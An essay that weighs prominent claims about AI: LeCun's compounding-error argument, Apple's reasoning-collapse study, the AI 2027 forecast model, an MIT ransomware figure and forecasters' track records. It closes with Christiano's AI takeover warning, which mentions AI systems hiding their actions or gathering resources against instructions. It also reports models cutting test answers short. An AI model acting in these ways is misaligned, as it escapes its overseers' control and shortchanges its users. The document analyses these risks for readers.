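The third assumption, that a text never recovers from an error, weakens LeCun's conclusion the most. Fridman asked him whether there might be a "gravitational pull towards the truth". LeCun replied that training can cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but unusual questions will always cause errors. That is a reason to think models will keep making errors, but it doesn't show that they can't correct them.

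To see what correction does, suppose a text that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and one that is off track recovers with probability c. After many steps, the share of texts on track, s, settles where as many go wrong as recover:

s × e = (1 − s) × c, which gives s = c / (c + e)

If e is 1% and c is 20%, the share is about 95%, however long the text gets. This differs from the chance that the text never contained a mistake, but someone who wants a correct answer usually cares only whether a mistake remains at the end.

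### What a proof checker changes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

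If one line in a million went wrong and nobody repaired anything, LeCun's formula would give a 17-million-line proof about one chance in 24 million of being flawless. But people and models that write in Lean can run the checker, see what fails and try again. Even if 1% of attempts at a line failed, writing 17 million correct lines would take only about 172,000 extra attempts, provided the checker caught every failure. A longer proof then takes more work, but its chance of success doesn't shrink towards zero.

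Outsiders also checked the finished proof. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through all 175,187 modules and rejected none.

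People use several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. He had just built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it also accepted Alpöge's proof.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) objects that many people wrongly credited AI alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have done it without him. This correction is fair, but the formula still fails, because a mathematician, a language model and a checker together produced an enormous text without a single faulty step. Errors therefore don't put a fixed limit on how long a correct text can be.

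The proof is weaker evidence about work that no program can check. Medical advice and political analysis have no equivalent of Lean, so a model's mistakes there may go undetected.

LeCun could not easily reply that adding a checker is the redesign he asked for, because his lecture recommended abandoning generative models altogether and listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models were not good for. He was still calling language models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

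He also argues that safe and useful AI needs a "world model" that predicts the results of its actions (Brown University, 2026). That argument could be right even though the formula fails.

### Did Apple's researchers show that AI can't reason?

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and their colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. Their central claim was that the models suffer "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". Near that point, the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more.

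One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Giving the models the method for solving the puzzle didn't help.

The study was better designed than many AI tests. A model may have seen the questions in a standard mathematics test during training, whereas the researchers could vary these puzzles and used a program to check every move. The failure of expensive systems at a children's puzzle was also striking. But the title suggested more than the results could show. It relied on the premise that a model isn't really thinking if it can't write out a long list of moves without a mistake.

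Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published a reply within days, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main objections:

- **Output limits.** The longest solutions would not fit in the space the models had. Some models also stopped early on purpose, and one wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".
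- **Impossible puzzles.** In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution, but the researchers counted every attempt as a failure.
- **A different format.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always got it right. He ran too few trials for a firm result.

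Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens to write, and the models' limit was 64,000 tokens. The table uses his estimate to show how long each answer would be. The last column applies LeCun's formula to moves, assuming a 1% chance of error on each.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
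| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Lawsen was right that a 15-disk answer could not fit within the limit. But as he acknowledges, most of the models had already collapsed before nine disks, when their answers would still have fit. He suggests that they stopped early without needing to.

Shojaee and colleagues answered this well in a revised version of the paper. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255, which is an error and not a decision to stop. In the river puzzle, they mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

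The researchers dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They indirectly acknowledged that a boat for three was too small, explaining that the river puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where the best boat size is four.

They also defended asking for a list of moves instead of a program. Programs for these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce one without working anything out. They compared this to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student does. This is a fair reason to doubt Lawsen's third objection, but it doesn't show that a long list of moves is a good test of reasoning.

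As the last column of the table suggests, a small, steady error rate could also explain what looks like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. LeCun's formula suits this test better than it suits most writing, because one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong and no checker returns it for correction.

To test whether randomness in how models choose words was to blame, the researchers turned it off for one model, and the model still collapsed. But a model can make mistakes without any randomness, so this test doesn't rule out a steady error rate. Better evidence against a steady rate is that one model managed more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

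The findings about those models have therefore held up fairly well. The researchers also suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis only 17 months later, which makes such a barrier much harder to believe in.

### Was the model behind "AI 2027" any good?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people within a few years, along with a computer model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. The project claimed only that 2027 was a plausible date for the story's events, not that it was their middle estimate. Someone who knew only the title could easily have missed this.

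AI 2027 told a vivid story, and its simulation gave the impression that somebody had calculated the dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines how the simulation produced them. The pseudonymous writer, a computational physicist who disclaims any expertise in AI, describes the simulation as fairly simple, at about 300 lines of code.

Much of the argument was about how the model extended a trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every six months, growth is exponential. The model also gave some probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

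To see how much depends on this choice, suppose the first doubling takes six months and we want to know when AI will manage a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours. These figures are illustrative and aren't the model's settings.

| Longest task AI can do at the start | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 66 months | 41 months |
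| One second | 137 months | 55 months |

Starting from one second instead of one hour delays the result by about six years if the doubling is steady, but by little more than one year if it accelerates. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 60 months wherever it starts, because the doubling time shrinks so quickly. With accelerating doubling, the predicted date therefore depends mainly on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on what AI can do today.

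There may be good reasons to expect some acceleration, such as AI helping to develop better AI. But the forecasters needed to justify the particular curve, and several readers thought they hadn't. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises the critique, says its writer had already found the curve suspicious and gave the curve a probability of roughly zero when trying out the code.

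The forecasters took the criticism well. One of them, Eli Lifland, checked a draft of the critique for errors and released an updated model before the critique was published. titotal thought the update resolved some of the objections but not most of them. In their reply, the forecasters accepted that the model was imperfect but called it the "least bad" available. They said publishing it let others see where their estimates came from and improve on them.

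*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique's substance but considers some of its demands for a close fit with past data excessive. It also calls the word "bad" in the critique's title unnecessary.

The underlying disagreement is about what a weak model is good for. The critic objected most to people basing life decisions on a model before it had a strong justification or had been tested successfully against data. Defenders replied that people have to plan for some date, and that without a model they would just be relying on another guess. Both points are reasonable, but the best of several poor models may still add little to an informed guess.

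AI has advanced very quickly since then, which supports the forecasters' general expectation of rapid progress. But this doesn't show that the model was sound, because forecasters can be right without good reasons. The critique gave readers good reason to trust the model less, but not to conclude that powerful AI was a long way off.

### Does AI drive 80% of ransomware attacks?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in their April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan and the other two at Safe Security, which sells security products.

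The claim sounded like careful measurement because it came with a famous university's name, a sample of 2,811 attacks and a figure of 80.83%. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

The researchers named eight criminal groups that they believed used AI and counted every attack by those groups, without checking the attacks themselves for signs of AI. This gave 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%. The unstated premise is that if a group uses AI for anything, AI drives all its attacks, but a group could use AI only for a minor task such as writing emails.

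The total of 2,811 attacks is also suspect, because it exactly matches the combined 2024 attacks of the ten leading "AI-associated" groups listed in another table in the paper. Eight of the ten are the groups behind the 80%, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. The 80% therefore seems to be the share of ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. The total leaves out attacks by anyone else, so the percentage can't describe ransomware in general, even if all eight groups used AI constantly.

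Security researchers criticized the paper in October 2025, mostly for its lack of evidence that the groups used AI. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that none of the US government advisories the paper cited mentions AI. WannaCry and NotPetya, which the paper gives as past examples of AI-powered attacks, date from 2017 and spread by exploiting known flaws in Windows, without any AI.

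Kevin Beaumont, one of the most prominent critics, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his explanation that criminals usually get in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody has updated. He added, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". That also goes further than his evidence, because a criminal who used a stolen password may have had AI's help in writing the email that tricked someone into revealing it. Beaumont's points about break-in methods gave him good grounds for rejecting the 80%, but they don't show that the true figure is zero.

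MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that this followed widespread criticism, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that an accompanying blog post got a more neutral title. AI agents have since carried out real cyberattacks, such as the one on Hugging Face in 2026. These attacks make the paper's general warning look more sensible, but they aren't evidence of who used AI in 2024.

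### Faults the four share, and faults they don't

Each argument contained something sound. LeCun's algebra was correct, the models Apple tested did fail, the forecasters' code ran, and criminals had carried out the attacks that the MIT team counted. But each argument reached its conclusion through a mistaken assumption that most listeners would not have noticed. All four headlines ("doomed", "illusion", "2027" and "80%") also overstated the work behind them.

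Some of the assumptions were worse than others. LeCun's formula roughly describes the systems that write without correcting themselves, and some do. Long lists of moves test something, even if it isn't reasoning in general. An accelerating trend in AI is a serious possibility. The MIT team's assumption was by far the weakest, because the sources they cited didn't support it and the calculation would have been wrong even if those sources had.

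That paper was also the easiest for a novice to check. It takes a minute to open a cited advisory and search for "AI", and checking the total takes only addition. A listener could have found the gap in LeCun's argument by asking what happens when a model corrects itself. Lawsen needed more knowledge to discover that some puzzles were impossible, and few readers of "AI 2027" could have judged its growth curve without help from someone like titotal.

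The speakers also reacted differently to criticism. LeCun repeated his conclusion, Apple's researchers removed the faulty puzzles but kept their main claim, and MIT withdrew its paper. The forecasters revised their model and helped their critic. They had also published their code, which let outsiders find so much wrong with it. Judging experts only by how many faults others have found therefore favours those who show less of their work.

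## Whose predictions about AI have held up?

A badly argued forecast can still come true, so it also makes sense to judge people who make claims about AI by comparing their predictions with what happened. Political experts were similarly hard to judge in the 1980s, when highly credentialed analysts disagreed so deeply about the Cold War that Philip Tetlock began to wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

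### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, people need an event they can recognise, a deadline and a probability. A common method is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

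Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose seven out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each of them a 70% chance averages 0.21, and one who was certain of all ten averages 0.30. A forecaster who said 90% each time averages 0.25, the same as one who said 50% each time.

Vague claims are hard to test this way. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* compares this with Meta's accounts, which show revenue growing by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. The claim looks clearly wrong, but Zitron gave no date or figure, so a defender can always say that Meta will still fail eventually. A warning that AI "could soon escape our control" is just as hard to disprove, because "soon" sets no deadline and "could" allows for nothing happening.

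### Most forecasters expected too little

Superforecasters are people with proven records in forecasting contests, mostly on world politics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. It concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

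| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
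| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most people's. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. A month after his review came out, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

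Part of the error was reasonable. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether AI's recent burst of progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between what the two outcomes implied. The burst lasted. Forecasters also got some things right, including that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Todd may even have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

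The review has limits as a ranking of who to believe. Todd isn't neutral. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he was grading some of his own informal predictions. The questions also overlap, because a single period of fast AI progress raised test scores, task lengths and revenue together, so five underestimates are closer to one mistake than to five. Company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic whatever happens, and that optimism would have made their predictions less accurate if progress had slowed.

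Those leaders look much worse in a stricter tally. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's forecast that it would write 90% of code. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions. The two reviews also disagree less than they seem to, because Todd thinks that what leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months, and a ledger with fixed deadlines counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss.

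### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters about both the near future and human extinction, which makes it possible to check whether people who were good at one had distinctive views on the other. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made:

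| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions that all came out "yes", the specialists' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, both worse than the score from answering 50% every time.

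In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

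Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the average individual forecaster did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy.

The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter, so neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it about extinction. This is a weak test because only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI. More results will come in 2030.

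### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He had no doubt that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then added, "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic.

Both deadlines have passed, and American hospitals want more radiologists than ever. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 that year. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would now be worse.

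His remark combined a prediction about computers with advice about jobs. The prediction was at least partly right, since US regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology and a few can work without a doctor looking at the image. To give the advice, Hinton also had to assume that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once computers read scans well, which is a claim about medicine and economics, where he had no special expertise. If AI lets each radiologist read 20% more scans but doctors order 30% more, hospitals need about 8% more radiologists. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a modelling study, projects that growth in scanning will offset the time AI saves and that job losses are unlikely in the next five years. Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, cites another explanation, that regulation slows the adoption of AI.

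Hinton later admitted that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His correction is specific, but the claim about direction has no deadline and is much harder to score than his original prediction.

Hinton's critics can be careless too. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco Bay Area as evidence against him. Imaging techs take X-rays and scans, but Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who interpret them.

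### LeCun and the table

In his best-known wrong prediction, Yann LeCun underestimated what language models could learn. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he described an object sitting on a table. Everybody knows that if you push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

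By 2023 chatbots were answering that question correctly. Models, including text-only ones, could also answer similar questions that nobody had discussed on a podcast. LeCun's defenders therefore can't explain much by pointing out that his interview had put the example into writing, or that developers had started training models on pictures as well. A better defence is that describing what a pushed table does is different from predicting how real objects will move, as a robot must. LeCun may still be right that text is a poor way to learn to make such predictions. But he was wrong that models would never learn the simple fact he chose as his example.

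Hinton's prediction overestimated AI, while LeCun's underestimated it. Both men were most confident about a step in their reasoning that their research didn't cover, which for Hinton was how hospitals hire and for LeCun was what the world's text contains. Two predictions are far too few to rank them as forecasters, and neither was about catastrophe.

### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project's predictions are easier to score than most. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes claims about the future as "often frustratingly vague" and gives many figures and dates in its own story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the story's pace, later revised to about 75%. The group was grading its own work, and the 70 to 90% figure that Todd quotes also comes from the group. The story underestimated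 revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

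Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They were therefore right to change their minds if METR's estimate is correct, but METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

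The forecast will look worse if AI companies still depend on human researchers at the start of 2028, and better if one of them has handed its research over to AI and keeps advancing. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer, and companies keep that private. The forecast about experts will be easier to check, but we will learn less from it, because a probability near 50% scores about the same whatever happens.

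The exception for a slowdown could also become an excuse, unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a slowdown. Anthropic's six-week training delay shouldn't count, because the same group estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Keeping the old forecasts also matters, because a group that revises its dates every few months will end up close to the truth just before the event. A fair comparison uses forecasts that everyone made the same length of time before the event.

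### A high risk within three years

Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" at the start of his first Toronto lecture, on 9 November 2026. He had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped the actual chance was lower because governments might step in.

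A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also said that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

Christiano gave definitions, dates and rough numbers, which is much more than most people who warn about AI give. Some coverage lost this precision. The subtitle of Wells's article has him saying that AI "will probably kill most of us". He actually said that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. A cause with a 30% chance can be the most likely one if every other cause has a lower chance.

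If 2027 ends without a takeover, many people will say that Christiano was wrong. They will have very little reason to. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a warning is accurate and that the true risk is only 0.1% a year. Bayes' rule gives the listener's confidence in the warning after nothing happens:

| Warning | Chance of no takeover if the warning is accurate | Confidence in the warning afterwards |
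|---|---|---|
| 1% in one year | 99% | 49.8% |
| 10% in one year | 90% | 47% |
| 50% in three years | 50% | 33% |

One quiet year hardly affects a 10% warning, because the warning implied that a quiet year was nine times as likely as a takeover. But if someone repeated the warning every year for ten years and nothing happened, the listener's confidence in the warning would drop to about 26%. The coin flip is the most open to being proved wrong of Christiano's claims, but it applies only if developers continue at full speed, so if governments or companies slow them down, nobody will find out whether it was right.

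A takeover would be overwhelming evidence for the warning, but it would come too late to be useful, so it is better to look for earlier signs. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027, though its failure to appear by then would be weak evidence against him. The warning would become more credible if investigators kept catching capable AI systems hiding their actions or gathering resources against instructions. It would become less credible if systems far more capable than today's worked for years under inspection that could reliably expose such behaviour, and inspectors found none.

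### From capabilities to catastrophe

Correctly predicting AI's test scores doesn't show that someone can predict its dangers. People who forecast capabilities can extrapolate from years of earlier results, and they soon find out when they are wrong. No AI system has ever taken over, so nobody can work out how often takeovers happen or practise predicting them.

Two forecasters could both give an 80% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2030, but disagree only about what happens afterwards. If one thinks people would then have a 50% chance of losing control and the other thinks 1%, their estimates of a takeover are 40% and 0.8%. Their predictions about AI's abilities would score the same, so even a perfect record on capabilities couldn't show which of them to believe. This may be one reason why accuracy and worry were unrelated in the tournament.

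Forecasters also don't know how far their skill extends to unusual questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how much of that success carries over to conditional questions, such as how a particular winner would change the chance of a stock market crash. Christiano's coin flip is a conditional forecast about an event with no precedent.

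A person's record of predicting AI capabilities matters when their view of the danger depends on those predictions. A sceptic who dismissed the risk in 2024 because they thought AI was decades away from original mathematics has lost that reason, and needs another one or should become more worried. Rapid progress doesn't weaken the argument of a sceptic who expected it but thinks engineers will keep such systems under control. Likewise, a person who predicted both rapid progress and disaster has so far been right only about the progress.
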